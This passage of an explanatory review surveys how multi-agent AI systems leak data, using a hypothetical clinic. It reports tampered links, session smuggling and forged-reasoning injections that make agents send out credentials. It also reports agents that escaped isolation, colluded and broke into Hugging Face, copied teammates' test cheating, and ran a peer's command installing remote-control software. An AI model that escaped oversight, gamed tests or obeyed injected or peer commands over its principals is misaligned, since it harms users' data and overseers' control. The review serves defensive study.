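|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of three | 93.1% | 95.2% | 96.3% |
| Tree, with two parents and two children each | 40.7% | 90.4% | 93.7% |
| Complete, with three agents that all talk to each other | 43.9% | 96.3% | 94.9% |
| Random links among four agents | 51.5% | 82.6% | 89.2% |

He and colleagues conclude that chains are the most vulnerable, which is clearly true only for changed answers. The other agents could notice a wrong answer and argue with it, whereas an extra function did not stop the program from working. The victim's position also mattered. In the complete arrangement, tampering with messages to the last agent to speak, instead of the second, raised the success rate for changed answers from 43.9% to 95.3%. (For Camel, the paper's tables swap several figures for the tree and complete arrangements, so a comparison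 of those two is unreliable.)

Attack success rates differed widely between two ready-made systems for writing software. MetaGPT, which works as a chain and has no step for checking messages, produced the attacker's code in 76% to 100% of runs. In ChatDev, tampering with messages to the agents playing chief executive and chief product officer never succeeded, which He and colleagues attribute to ChatDev's practice of fixing the goal and output of each phase. Tampering with messages to the chief technology officer or the programmer, which both take part in writing the code, succeeded 45% to 69% of the time.

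None of these goals was data theft, but an attacker in this position can read every message sent to the victim without deceiving any model. If the victim were the clinic's coordinator, the attacker would receive Ms Marques's chart details as soon as the records agent replied. Getting onto the link is harder. He and colleagues assume that eavesdropping techniques make this possible, particularly where agents run on different servers, but they do not demonstrate an interception. Encrypting the connections and signing the messages would make interception much harder.

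Later work has tried to make the tampering less obvious. *Attack the Messages, Not the Agents* trains an attack model to alter messages over several rounds, on the grounds that earlier methods relied on access to the agents or on overt persuasion. The attack by He and colleagues did depend on persuasion, and its success at changing answers in AutoGen's complete arrangement fell to 13.6% with the least persuasive of three prompts.

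### A hostile agent from outside

Some systems consult agents that belong to other organisations. An attacker who runs one of these agents does not need to break in, because the victim's system contacts it. *Seven Security Challenges That Must be Solved in Cross-domain Multi-agent LLM Systems* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) argues that safety measures designed for one company's agents fail here, since no common authority verifies identities or keeps a full log. An agent that is harmless on its own may reveal secrets when an untrusted peer asks for them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that an organisation may be unable to see how a compromise reached it from another organisation's agent. Both arguments concern what could happen and are not supported by measurements.

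Unit 42, the research group at Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated a technique it calls agent session smuggling. The technique uses the Agent-to-Agent Protocol, which lets two agents hold a continuing conversation and remember earlier turns. In the demonstration, a user asked a financial assistant for an investment portfolio and then for a briefing on the AI market. The assistant delegated the briefing to an outside research assistant, which the researchers had made malicious. Before returning the briefing, the research assistant asked a series of harmless-looking clarification questions, and the financial assistant answered them.

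In doing so it disclosed its chat history, its system instructions, and a list of its tools with their schemas (descriptions of the input each tool takes). The activity log shows 17 entries between the original request and the final answer, all part of this side conversation. The user would probably have noticed nothing, since an ordinary chat window shows only the finished briefing. In a second demonstration, which assumed the attacker already knew the assistant's tools, the research assistant got it to buy ten shares the user had not asked for.

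This was a proof of concept, and Unit 42 had not seen the attack in real use. Unit 42 gave no success rate and did not consider the attack a flaw in the protocol, since any system that remembers a conversation could have the same problem. The first demonstration is still arguably the most direct case of theft by message, because the data left the system in the replies and the attacker needed no email tool or web request.

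Clarification questions are hard to police because many are legitimate. Suppose the clinic's coordinator asks an insurer's agent whether Ms Marques's visit is covered. The insurer's agent may reasonably ask for her policy number and perhaps the reason for the visit. A question about her other medication would look much the same, and the coordinator would have to decide whether the insurer was entitled to the answer. If it decided wrongly, it would be treating the insurer's agent as having authority it lacks.

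### Agents that turn without an attacker

A misaligned agent can act against its users without an outsider controlling it, and its messages may contain nothing unusual. It receives the same requests, charts and calendar entries as an aligned agent.

In 2025 Anthropic tested 16 models from several companies as agents inside simulated firms. One scenario involved a military contractor with access to sensitive defence blueprints, where the model's assigned goal conflicted with what the firm was doing. VentureBeat reported that all 16 models shared confidential documents at least some of the time, and that one justified the leak on national security grounds. The Decoder reported that the assigned goal could be as simple as protecting American interests, and that telling models not to disclose information reduced the leaks but did not stop them.

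The researchers invented the firm and built the conflict into the scenario, and "at least some of the time" would include a model that leaked once in many runs. The result suggests that an agent with ordinary access can choose to leak, but gives little idea of how often this would happen in a real office. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with newer models, described four further failures: sabotaging code, assisting fraud, mislabelling, and coaching whistleblowers.

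OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a real incident from July 2026. Agents in internal cybersecurity tests, running with reduced safeguards, got around controls meant to isolate them from the internet and from each other. They used an internal software store as a message board to share discoveries and stolen access. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for ways to pass their tests. They obtained limited private data there, and agents running GPT-5.6 Sol copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset. This counts as exfiltration, even though the agents wanted a better score and had no evident interest in the data itself. The incident did not affect OpenAI's customers' data.

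One cause OpenAI lists is that agents adopted one another's goals. In one example, an agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's system, noting in its reasoning that the task did not call for it. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI also blames cheating that training had reinforced, persistence at tasks that looked impossible, and unauthorised communication. It thinks the communication grew out of training agents to work in teams.

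How much the agents influenced each other is uncertain. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that an agent was unlikely to find the message board unless it was already exploring ways to cheat. The agents on the board were therefore not a fair sample, and many might have misbehaved anyway.

### Cheating that spreads

Experimenters can address this selection problem by choosing which agents see a colleague's misconduct. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 such experiments with about 20,000 agents on six commercial models. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. Agents could open a shared record of their teammates' submissions and whether the system had accepted them.

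Vaid measured how often agents cheated on coding tests. Of agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna, 7% cheated when working alone. When the record contained a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of agents that saw only honest work. Vaid did not measure data theft.

Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. In an experiment where an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 34% of agents still cheated after seeing one. In networks of 256 agents, where nothing was labelled as accepted, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Cheating sometimes carried over to a new problem. When agents in one experiment moved on to a new problem in the same conversation, 70% of those who had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those who had not. In the large networks,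 however, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

The model also mattered. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the results are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts. In a later case, cheating began without a planted example, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. An agent found a loophole in the checking of mathematical proofs. The system automatically added accepted proofs to a shared library, where other agents came across the fraudulent ones while looking for good techniques.

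Whether leaking would spread in the same way as cheating depends on why cheating spreads. Vaid offers two explanations. Agents may treat the accepted label as permission, which would carry over to a team whose record shows whole charts being sent out without complaint. Some evidence supports this. With no teammates' work in view, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated when their instructions said that code passing the visible tests is accepted, while only 4 of 68 agents in teams cheated without that sentence in their instructions. Agents may also learn a method from the record, because it shows working code that gets past the test. That would matter less for leaks, since an agent hardly needs to be shown how to forward a chart.

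### What each attacker can read

The value of any of these positions to a data thief depends largely on what the agent, or the attacker, gets to read.

| Position | What the attacker must control | What comes within reach | How the attacker receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infected agent | One piece of text the agent reads | The agent's context, any shared memory, and whatever its tools and colleagues will return | Only if some agent sends it out |
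| Tampered link | The connection to one agent | Every message to that agent, but not what it looks up itself | Directly, by reading the messages |
| Hostile outside agent | An agent that the victim consults | Whatever the victim includes in its requests and replies | Directly, in the conversation |
| Misaligned agent | Nothing | Everything its job allows it to read | There may be no outside recipient |

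Infecting an agent is a rather indirect way to steal data. An attacker who does this through the clinic's booking form cannot see the scheduling agent's context, and gets nothing until a message passes through a sink. A hostile outside agent receives less data at first but can keep asking for more. An attacker who tampers with a link can read only the messages sent over it. Messages to the clinic's messaging agent would reveal an email address and a time, while those to the coordinator would include diagnoses.

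Shared memory reduces these differences. The infected scheduling agent has information about Ms Marques's diabetes only because the coordinator forwarded it. In a system like Lee and Tiwari's, where every agent receives the complete message history, it would also have the rest of the conversation, and an attacker would have little reason to prefer the coordinator. Shared memory had a similar but milder effect in Gupta and colleagues' tests, without any attacker. A misaligned agent also benefits from shared memory, which it can read from the start without having to persuade anyone.

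## Why a model misjudges who is speaking

An attacker who types instructions into the comment field of the clinic's booking form needs the scheduling agent to follow them. The comment arrives as a tool result, which models are trained to treat as information rather than as commands. If the agent obeys it anyway, the cause may be source confusion. Ye and colleagues argue that models infer who is speaking mainly from how the text sounds, and much less from its role tag. To test this, they needed a way to measure which role a model assigns to a piece of text, because the model's answers alone do not reveal it.

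### Reading a role inside the model

A model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called its hidden state, which every layer of the network updates. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some property of the text from those numbers. Ordinary conversations would be poor training data for a probe that detects roles, because messages in user tags tend to be questions, and the probe might learn to recognise questions instead of roles.

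Ye and colleagues avoided this problem by using text that belongs to no role. They took 250 passages from the kind of web text that models train on and made five copies of each, wrapped in the tags for system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool messages. The wording was identical, and they added filler text where needed to control for a passage's position, which also affects its hidden states. Any difference between the copies' hidden states therefore had to come from the tags. They then trained a linear classifier at each layer on the passage's tokens, excluding the tags.

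For a token *t* with hidden state *h*ₜ, the probe gives each role a probability. Userness is the probability it gives to the user role:

Userness(*t*) = P(user | *h*ₜ)

CoTness is the probability that a token belongs to the model's own reasoning, or chain of thought. Toolness, Assistantness and Systemness are the same measure for the tool, assistant and system roles. The researchers used a probe only if it could also identify the roles in real, correctly tagged conversations that it had not seen in training.

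### Style against the tag

The first test used a short conversation about growing tomatoes with gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The model's reasoning averaged 85% CoTness with the correct tags and 83% with every tag removed. When the researchers wrapped the whole conversation in user tags, the reasoning scored 85% CoTness and only 2% Userness. The probe was trained only on the effect of tags, but it was responding to the way the text was written.

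A larger test more closely resembled prompt injection. The researchers measured the Userness of user messages from 200 conversations twice, once with the correct tag and once with the whole conversation tagged as tool output.

| Model | Userness, tagged as user | Userness, tagged as tool output | Toolness, tagged as tool output |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
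| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

Style affected Userness far more than the tag did. Changing the tag lowered Userness by 3 to 12 percentage points, but it stayed between 76% and 88% in the middle column. It would have been close to zero there if the tag decided how the model classified the text.

The system role behaved differently in gpt-oss-20b, where Systemness depended mostly on position. Untagged text at the start of a conversation scored close to 100%, while a correctly tagged system message placed 100 tokens in scored about 5%. A developer's rules may therefore influence the model partly because they come first.

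### From a misread role to a stolen file

Ye and colleagues then tested whether Userness is related to theft. They gave an agent running on gpt-oss-20b a command-line tool, a folder containing a file of simulated credentials, and a web page to summarise. The page contained a hidden command to send the credentials file to an outside server. The command was always the same, but the researchers wrote 212 versions of the text around it, some of which stated or implied who had written the command. They ran 1,000 trials and measured the Userness of the command alone.

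The agent sent the file out in 2% of trials in the group with the lowest Userness and 70% of trials in the group with the highest. Userness still predicted whether the theft succeeded after the researchers accounted for which role the surrounding text claimed. They estimated that a rise of ten percentage points in Userness was associated with about 1.8 times the odds of theft.

They also tested a more powerful attack. Models generally act on their own earlier reasoning without checking it again, so an injection that passes for that reasoning should carry more weight than a fake user command. The researchers had another language model write passages that resembled the target's reasoning and concluded that the request was allowed. They tried these forgeries on OpenAI models from 2025, including GPT-5, in a similar file-theft task with 100 web pages. Ordinary injections succeeded 0% to 2% of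 the time on most models and 26% of the time on gpt-oss-20b. Adding forged reasoning raised the rate to between 56% and 70% on every model. (A trial counted as a success if the agent tried to send the file, whether or not the upload worked.)

The researchers tested two variations on harmful chat requests, not on the theft task, and the results help explain why the forgeries worked. In the first, they replaced plausible justifications with absurd ones that had no bearing on safety. The absurd versions had a 60% success rate, compared with 63% for the plausible ones, so the quality of the argument seems to have mattered little. In the second, they kept each argument but reworded it to remove the style of the model's reasoning. Average success fell from 61% to 10%. On gpt-oss-20b, where they could measure it, CoTness fell from 79% to 29%. The model's real reasoning averaged 68%, lower than the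 original forgeries.

These attack rates are now out of date for the leading commercial models. In a June 2026 write-up, Ye and colleagues reported that such models mostly resist forged reasoning, apparently because they have learned to discount reasoning that doesn't resemble their own style. *I Think, Therefore I Attack* (2026), a later study of newer reasoning agents, found that sensitivity to injected reasoning varies between models, so a defence that works on one may fail on another. It also raises the problem that experiments of this kind may not isolate the effect of style, because its most faithful imitations were real reasoning from the target model and so also contained the model's plan for the task.

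### Recognising a role or remembering an attack

Ye and colleagues distinguish two ways a model can resist an injection. With role perception, the model recognises that a command came from a web page or a calendar note, and ignores it however it is worded. With attack memorisation, it recognises that the command resembles attacks in its training data.

An agent that perceived roles and one that relied on memory would both protect the clinic against a note that crudely demanded every patient's records. If the note instead asked for Ms Marques's chart in the polite, routine language of a referral, the agent that relied on memory might find nothing suspicious in it. The agent that perceived roles would still ignore the request, because calendar notes have no authority to request charts.

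Memorisation also causes problems when nobody is attacking. A model that treats requests to send out files as suspicious must do so for everyone, including a receptionist with a good reason to send a chart to a specialist. The decision then depends on how dangerous the request looks to the model instead of on who made it. Ye and colleagues have a similar worry about forged reasoning. If a model learns to discount text that looks like reasoning, it may stop acting consistently on its own reasoning, which then becomes a less reliable explanation of what it does.

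They conclude that current defences rest on memorisation. Part of their evidence is that models with near-perfect scores on standard injection tests have failed almost every time against skilled people who keep adapting their attacks. They also cite a May 2026 paper in which Claude Opus 4.5 failed against 11% of a set of automated attacks and GPT-5.4 against 25%. These results show that the defences are brittle, but not that memorisation is the reason, since a model could also identify the source of an instruction correctly and still follow it.

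*IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) provides some indirect support for the memorisation theory. It tested 32 model configurations on instructions hidden in tool results. On average, models resisted instructions to disclose data or take unauthorised actions better than instructions to change the content of an answer or divert the task. A model that gave tool results no authority should ignore both kinds. The difference suggests that models have learned to recognise dangerous requests better than sources that lack authority. But it could also mean that models identify the source correctly and still follow instructions that seem harmless.

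### How much of this is cause

The probe results cover four open-weight models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, and all 1,000 trials with varied framing used the smallest of these. Probes need access to hidden states, so outside researchers cannot run them on closed models. Ye and colleagues say that roles in gpt-oss-20b are especially easy to separate with a linear probe, so it may also be an unusually convenient model to study. Reasoning was less often linearly separable in other models.

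Linear probes assume that a role corresponds to a direction in hidden-state space. If tags and style each push a token in that direction, either one can give the token a high score. The paper interprets this to mean that the model has a single feature for both, though it acknowledges in a footnote that the two may only overlap. A model could therefore also represent the tag separately, in a way the probe does not measure.

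Role confusion may cause attacks to succeed or only accompany success. The trials with varied framing show a strong association, but the surrounding text could have affected the agent in other ways, for example by making the command more noticeable. The rewording experiment is stronger. The researchers changed the style while keeping the argument fixed, so it is good evidence that style causes success. It is harder to establish whether style works by changing the role the model assigns to the text. The most direct test would be to alter the model's hidden states.

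Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) did something similar in *Readable Before Actionable*, but used "role" in a slightly different sense, to mean whether a command in the prompt was an instruction to carry out or data to process. They used matched prompts to calculate the direction that separates the two. In a simple test where Qwen-2.5-7B had to choose between two tools, changing the hidden state along that direction in later layers switched the choice in 82% to 98% of cases. The same change in earlier layers never switched it, even though a probe could already read the role in layers before those where the edits had much effect.

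They then tried the same direction on AgentDojo, a standard set of tasks for testing prompt injection against agents. It separated successful attacks from failed ones fairly well, but editing along it left the success rate close to the original 34.6%. Editing along a direction calculated from successful and failed attacks in the same environment lowered the rate to 21.2%. Llama-3.1-8B gave a similar result. A role signal can evidently predict an attack's success without being a useful way to stop it. This does not refute Ye and colleagues, because the models were smaller and older and the role was not the one in the tag. But it does mean that a strong association between Userness and theft is not enough to establish the mechanism.

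The association also holds in newer models. Gupta and Tembey (*Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, 2026) adapted the role probes to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B and measured how much injected text resembled a system message. They scored each detector by how often it ranked an attack above a harmless input. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Detector | Successful attacks, Qwen | Failed attacks, Qwen | Successful attacks, Gemma | Failed attacks, Gemma |
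|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role probe | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| Attention to the untrusted text | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Probe for the presence of an injection | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |

As the theory predicts, the role probe detected successful attacks better than failed ones, although a measure of attention showed this difference more clearly. The probe trained to detect injections was better at detecting failed attacks, probably because blatant attacks are easier both to detect and to resist. An alarm based on such a probe may therefore be least reliable for successful attacks, which matter most.

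Some failures do not look like misperception. Gupta and Tembey cite Dong and colleagues' study of 634 turns in which a probe had flagged an injection inside Qwen3-8B. In 47% of those turns, the model explicitly recognised the risk but took no defensive action.

Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, used models' written reasoning to work out where they go wrong when instructions conflict. They looked for three errors:

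- The model misses or misstates a relevant instruction.
- It finds the instructions but ranks them wrongly, which includes mistaking who gave one.
- It ranks them correctly in its reasoning and then violates that ranking in its answer.

Only the second kind of error includes source confusion. The most common error depended on the model, the task and the length of the conversation. Claude Sonnet 4.6's failures on safety tasks were mostly of the third kind. In one example, a model reasoned that it must not reveal an access code, then revealed the code in its answer while paraphrasing its instructions.

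Another of their tests suggests that models often retain the information they need. A system message told Gemma-4-31B to answer only in English, and a later user message asked for French. The model obeyed the system message 61.7% of the time when one unrelated exchange separated the two messages, and never when eight did. But when the researchers asked it directly whether the two instructions conflicted, it was almost always right. These tests mostly set system messages against user messages, so they bear less directly on text from tools. Source confusion is probably one of several reasons why agents obey injected commands, and the available evidence doesn't show how much it contributes.

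### Training models to respect the ranking

If models learned to judge roles by style, further training might teach them to give the tag more weight. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) argues that models already give it some weight. Developers train models to put system and user instructions ahead of tool results, and ordinary training conversations reinforce the habit because the models in them nearly always follow system messages. The paper also points out that attackers gain by forging role labels, which would be useless if labels had no effect on models' decisions. This is a fair objection to the idea that models ignore roles, but models could still accept imitations of them.

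The most thorough attempt at such training is OpenAI's *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), which trained GPT-5-Mini on simple tasks with conflicting instructions, such as a system message that forbids revealing a PIN and a user who tries to get it. The tasks were easy so that failures would reflect the conflict rather than the difficulty of the work. A second model, with no safety restrictions, wrote the attacks during training and revised them after seeing how GPT-5-Mini responded. A short program graded each answer. Some tasks penalised unnecessary refusals, because a model could otherwise score well by refusing everything that mentioned a password.

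| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average robustness across 16 tests | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| Injections resisted, OpenAI's internal test | 44% | 100% |
| Score on CyberSecEval 2, a public security test | 88% | 91% |
| Tasks on which human attackers succeeded | 36.2% | 11.7% |
| Chat answers preferred to those of OpenAI's older o1 model | 71% | 66% |

The gains extended to kinds of attack and task absent from training, which memorization of particular attacks alone can't easily explain. The human attackers also made more attempts against the trained model, averaging 52 per task compared with 33. Adding a monitor that checked each answer lowered their success rate to 7.1%.

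The training did not close the gap completely. When Guo and colleagues trained an attacking model against the finished version of GPT-5-Mini, the attacker's success rate started low and climbed steadily. They did not examine hidden states, so it is unclear whether GPT-5-Mini became better at perceiving roles or learned a broader set of warning signs. The perfect score on the internal injection test comes from a fixed set of attacks, the kind of test Ye and colleagues consider least informative.

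A more basic limit lies in the rule the model learned. Guo and colleagues define it as a set of acceptable responses that shrinks as each role, from system down to tool, adds its instructions. If *B*ᵢ₋₁ is the set still acceptable after the higher roles and *C*ᵢ is the set that satisfies the next role's instructions, then

*B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *C*ᵢ if the two sets overlap, and *B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ otherwise

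Under this rule, the model follows a lower-ranking instruction unless it conflicts with a higher-ranking one. Taken literally, this would let the model obey a calendar note telling it to send a stranger a copy of the appointment, as long as nobody at the clinic had forbidden it. OpenAI's own *Model Spec* is stricter because it gives instructions in tool results no authority by default. Kariyappa and Suh avoid the problem by treating any action that the higher-ranking parties haven't authorised as a conflict. That rule is better for the clinic, but it requires the model to work out what the receptionist's request covers.

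In current models, the boundary between users and tools is weaker than the one between the system and users. In McCauley and colleagues' tests, models followed the system's instructions over a conflicting user's 84.6% of the time, but followed the user's instructions over a conflicting tool result only 69.6% of the time. Overall scores ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%, and models that resisted users well did not necessarily resist tool results well. A clinic that chose a model for its resistance to users would be using the wrong score, because the booking form's text reaches the model through a tool.

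Some training research leaves out tools. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025), for example, used reinforcement learning to make models reason about which instruction has priority, but only for system and user messages. Other researchers have tried to make the role harder to miss by adding a signal of it to every token's numerical representation, where an attacker's text cannot imitate it. Models do not necessarily rely on this signal, however. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) examined such a signal in models trained on a five-level hierarchy and found that it mainly changed how readily they refused, with less effect on how accurately they resolved conflicts.

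*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that models cannot perfectly prevent prompt injection if they represent instructions and data in the same space without an enforced separation. Training therefore cannot guarantee protection for these models, but it could still make successful attacks rare. Checks outside the model can lower the rate further. Kariyappa and Suh had models review their own inputs or draft answers for conflicts, and the better of these checks reduced GPT-5.3's violations by 86% against fixed attacks and 45% against adaptive ones.

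### When the speaker is another agent

Ye and colleagues tested single agents reading web pages, so applying their results to messages between agents is inference. In the most relevant test, they tagged each model's own replies as tool output, and Assistantness stayed between 85% and 98%. In three of the four models, this was higher than the Userness of user messages under the same tag. In a team whose agents all run on one model, a reply from the scheduling agent would presumably look to the coordinator much like its own writing. The coordinator might then accept the reply's conclusions with less scrutiny than it would give a web page. Agents running on different models may be less prone to this, but Ye and colleagues did not test that.

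Agents delegate work in the same direct language that people use to give them tasks, so an instruction in another agent's reply would probably have high Userness even if it arrived as a tool result. The coordinator could then treat the scheduling agent's words as if they came from the receptionist.

Passing a message along may also change how the next agent classifies it. If the scheduling agent reports that somebody used the booking form to ask for a chart, it turns the stranger's command into a description, which may weaken it in the way that rewording weakened forged reasoning. If it instead writes only that the chart needs sending, the command reaches the next agent in a colleague's style, with no sign that it came from a stranger. Role probes on open-weight agents could help show which happens more often. Researchers could give an agent the same message under different tags, with and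 without the sender's name, and from the same or a different model.

Newer interfaces that label each message with its sender's name might help, particularly if developers train models to use the label. But if a message's style outweighs official role tags, it could outweigh a name label too. Ye and colleagues describe a related failure that needs no attacker or second agent, in which Claude models sometimes write text that sounds like a user's command and then, in a later turn, treat it as a real one. An agent that must ask before sending email could in effect approve its own request this way.

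The clinic can rely less on the model's judgement by having ordinary software check that the receptionist approved an email, or by keeping strangers' text away from the agent that plans the work. Better role perception would help where the clinic still relies on that judgement, but a coordinator that correctly identifies the scheduling agent as the speaker may still obey it.

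## Why agents drop their role or over-trust a peer

An agent that knows who is speaking can still serve the wrong party. It may take on its partner's role (role abandonment) or obey a peer that has no right to give orders (misplaced authority).

### Agents that echo their partners

*Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025) studied conversations between two agents that represent different parties. In one setting, a customer agent books a hotel room for someone, and a hotel agent tries to earn as much as possible. Each agent has its own instructions, tools and private scoring rule, and the two share only the text of their messages. The researchers call it echoing when one agent abandons its assigned identity and begins to talk or act like the other.

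In one example, a customer agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash told the hotel that it had saved the offer "for you" and asked if it could help with anything else. A purchasing agent running on o3, one of OpenAI's reasoning models, was supposed to buy battery cells but sent the supplier a formal sales proposal with a price per cell. In a car sale, the buyer's agent offered to include a backup camera, and the dealer's agent agreed without pointing out the mix-up.

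The researchers paired 22 versions of the customer agent with three of the seller, for 66 configurations. They ran more than 2,500 conversations about hotel rooms, cars, industrial supplies and medical check-ups. GPT-4o read each conversation and judged whether an agent had dropped its role. In the three sales settings, how often this happened varied widely between models.

| Customer agent's model | Conversations with echoing |
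|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64% to 73%, depending on the setting |
| GPT-4o | 17% (supplies) to 58% (cars) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.5% on average |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 9.1% on average |
| GPT-4.1 | 5% to 13% |
| GPT-5 | 2% to 10% |

Reasoning made little difference. Models that reasoned before answering echoed in 32.8% of conversations, compared with 37.7% for models that didn't, and raising the reasoning effort from low to high had no effect. Clearer instructions helped some models, but Gemini 2.5 Flash echoed about as often as before even when the prompt told the customer agent that it represented only the customer and had no responsibility for the hotel's revenue. About 93% of conversations ended in a completed deal, so a developer who checked only for completed deals would have missed the problem.

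The measured rate of echoing depends on which model judges the conversations. Human reviewers agreed with GPT-4o on 91.1% of the conversations they checked. But on a shared sample, GPT-4o found echoing in 28% of conversations, while three other models found it in 38% to 46%.

### Why it happens late in a conversation

Echoing began at turn 7.6 on average, and Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest that the agent's attention to its original instructions may decay as the conversation grows. *ATC* (2026), a paper on keeping agents in their roles, proposes a similar explanation for teams that share one conversation. The conversation fills up with other agents' planning, searching and checking, while each agent's role prompt stays the same. An agent should therefore drift towards the other agents' roles rather than at random. In a pilot analysis, agents that departed further from their own role also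 tended to resemble another agent's role more closely (a correlation of 0.76).

Echoing may depend on a conversation's stage as well as its length. Conversations with echoing lasted 9.6 turns on average, so an agent that began echoing at turn seven or eight was usually close to finishing the deal. At that stage, both sides repeat the same details and confirm them politely, so a customer's lines closely resemble a seller's. The study did not separate the effects of length and stage. GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 rarely echoed, but when they did, it was around turns three and four.

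The way an application assembles the conversation history also affects echoing. *SPASM* (2026), which simulates dialogues between agents with assigned personas, found substantial echoing across models when the software joined all the messages into one history. Building the history differently eliminated it. This fits the idea that formats with no place for another agent's words contribute to echoing. But Shekkizhar and colleagues gave each agent its own version of the history and still found echoing, so formatting can't explain all of it.

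An agent can also lose its role when its software restarts. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) reports that several agent programs have resumed old sessions without reloading the system prompt. The conversation may still describe the assigned identity, but the agent no longer reliably speaks as that character. If the clinic's records agent resumed work in this state, its context might describe a careful records clerk without the agent acting like one.

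The most successful remedy in *Echoing* was a structured reply, in which each agent briefly described its role in one field and wrote its message in another. The software passed only the message to the partner, and echoing fell to 9%. That figure shouldn't be compared with the overall rate of about one in three, because the researchers tried this remedy only with GPT and Claude Sonnet models. They left out Gemini 2.5, which had some of the highest rates, because it could not combine structured replies with tools. Reminding agents of their identity every few turns worked less well because it disrupted the conversation. *ATC* instead scores how well each reply fits the agent's role and has the agent rewrite poor replies before they enter the shared conversation.

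### From a lost role to a lost chart

The clinic's records agent protects charts only as long as its goal differs from the coordinator's. Suppose that after eight or nine exchanges about a complicated appointment, it adopts the coordinator's goal of getting the visit booked. It would stop checking whether the booking requires Ms Marques's test results and start looking for anything else that might be useful. The full chart might be useful, so the agent would disclose it. This would happen without any hidden instruction or false claim of identity, because no agent in the conversation would still be protecting the chart.

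This is a plausible route to a leak, but Shekkizhar and colleagues did not measure disclosure. Their judge looked for language, perspective and aims that belonged to the other role. They could also have counted leaks in the transcripts, because the customer agents were told not to reveal their budget or preferences and the hotel agents were told not to reveal discount codes.

One of its examples suggests that the two failures can occur separately. A customer agent running on Claude Sonnet 4, which the paper presents as a success at keeping its role, told the hotel that $170 a night was "pushing my budget", revealing roughly what it could afford. The buyer's agent that offered the dealer a backup camera, by contrast, lost its role without obviously revealing anything private. A model's echoing rate is therefore a poor estimate of how often it would leak.

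There are also reasons to expect a records agent to echo less. Customer agents echoed more often than seller agents, and a records agent is more like a seller because it speaks for an organisation and looks things up on request. In the medical check-ups, echoing appeared only with GPT-5 (2%), the Gemini 2.5 models (15% to 18%) and Llama 3.1 8B (30%). The researchers suspect that the doctor's clear authority over the patient kept the roles apart, although Llama 3.1 8B still echoed often. However, all of these agents represented separate parties, whereas the clinic's agents work for the same organisation and share a goal, which might make it easier for one to start doing another's job.

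### A harmful command from a colleague

Misplaced authority is easier to see when the instruction is plainly harmful. Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, built three small systems around an agent that could run commands on a computer. They tried to make it install software that would give an outsider control of the machine, and used the same command in each system:

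- A user typed the command to the agent.
- The agent found the command hidden in a document while answering an ordinary question.
- One agent read the document and passed the command to a second agent, which ran it.

The paper's figures changed considerably between versions.

| Source of the command | Models that ran it, earlier version (17 models) | Models that ran it, current version (18 models) |
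|---|---|---|
| User | 41.2% | 94.4% |
| Document | 52.9% | 83.3% |
| Another agent | 82.4% | 100% |

In the earlier version, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 30B refused the command when it came from another agent, but in the current version every model ran it. The current figures count a model as vulnerable if any of six variants of the attack worked, which probably explains much of the rise. The earlier version also described trust increasing steadily from users to documents to peers, but documents are now the least successful attack route.

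Lupinacci and colleagues say that models which resist a command from a user or document will run it when it comes from a peer. This is true in the current version, but it applies to very few models if resisting means refusing every variant. Only Llama 4 refused every variant a user typed, and only Llama 4, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro refused every variant hidden in a document. The number of variants that worked on each model is more informative.

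| Model | Worked from a user (of 6) | Worked from a document (of 6) | Worked from a peer (of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Claude 4 Opus | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| Llama 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| Average of all 18 models | 4.4 | 3.5 | 4.9 |

Across all models, about 81% of attempts through a peer succeeded, compared with about 74% of those typed by a user. The difference was much larger for the most cautious models. Claude 4 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus and Llama 4 refused most or all of the commands a user typed, but ran most of the same commands for another agent. This is worrying for anyone who chooses a model because it resists attacks in chat.

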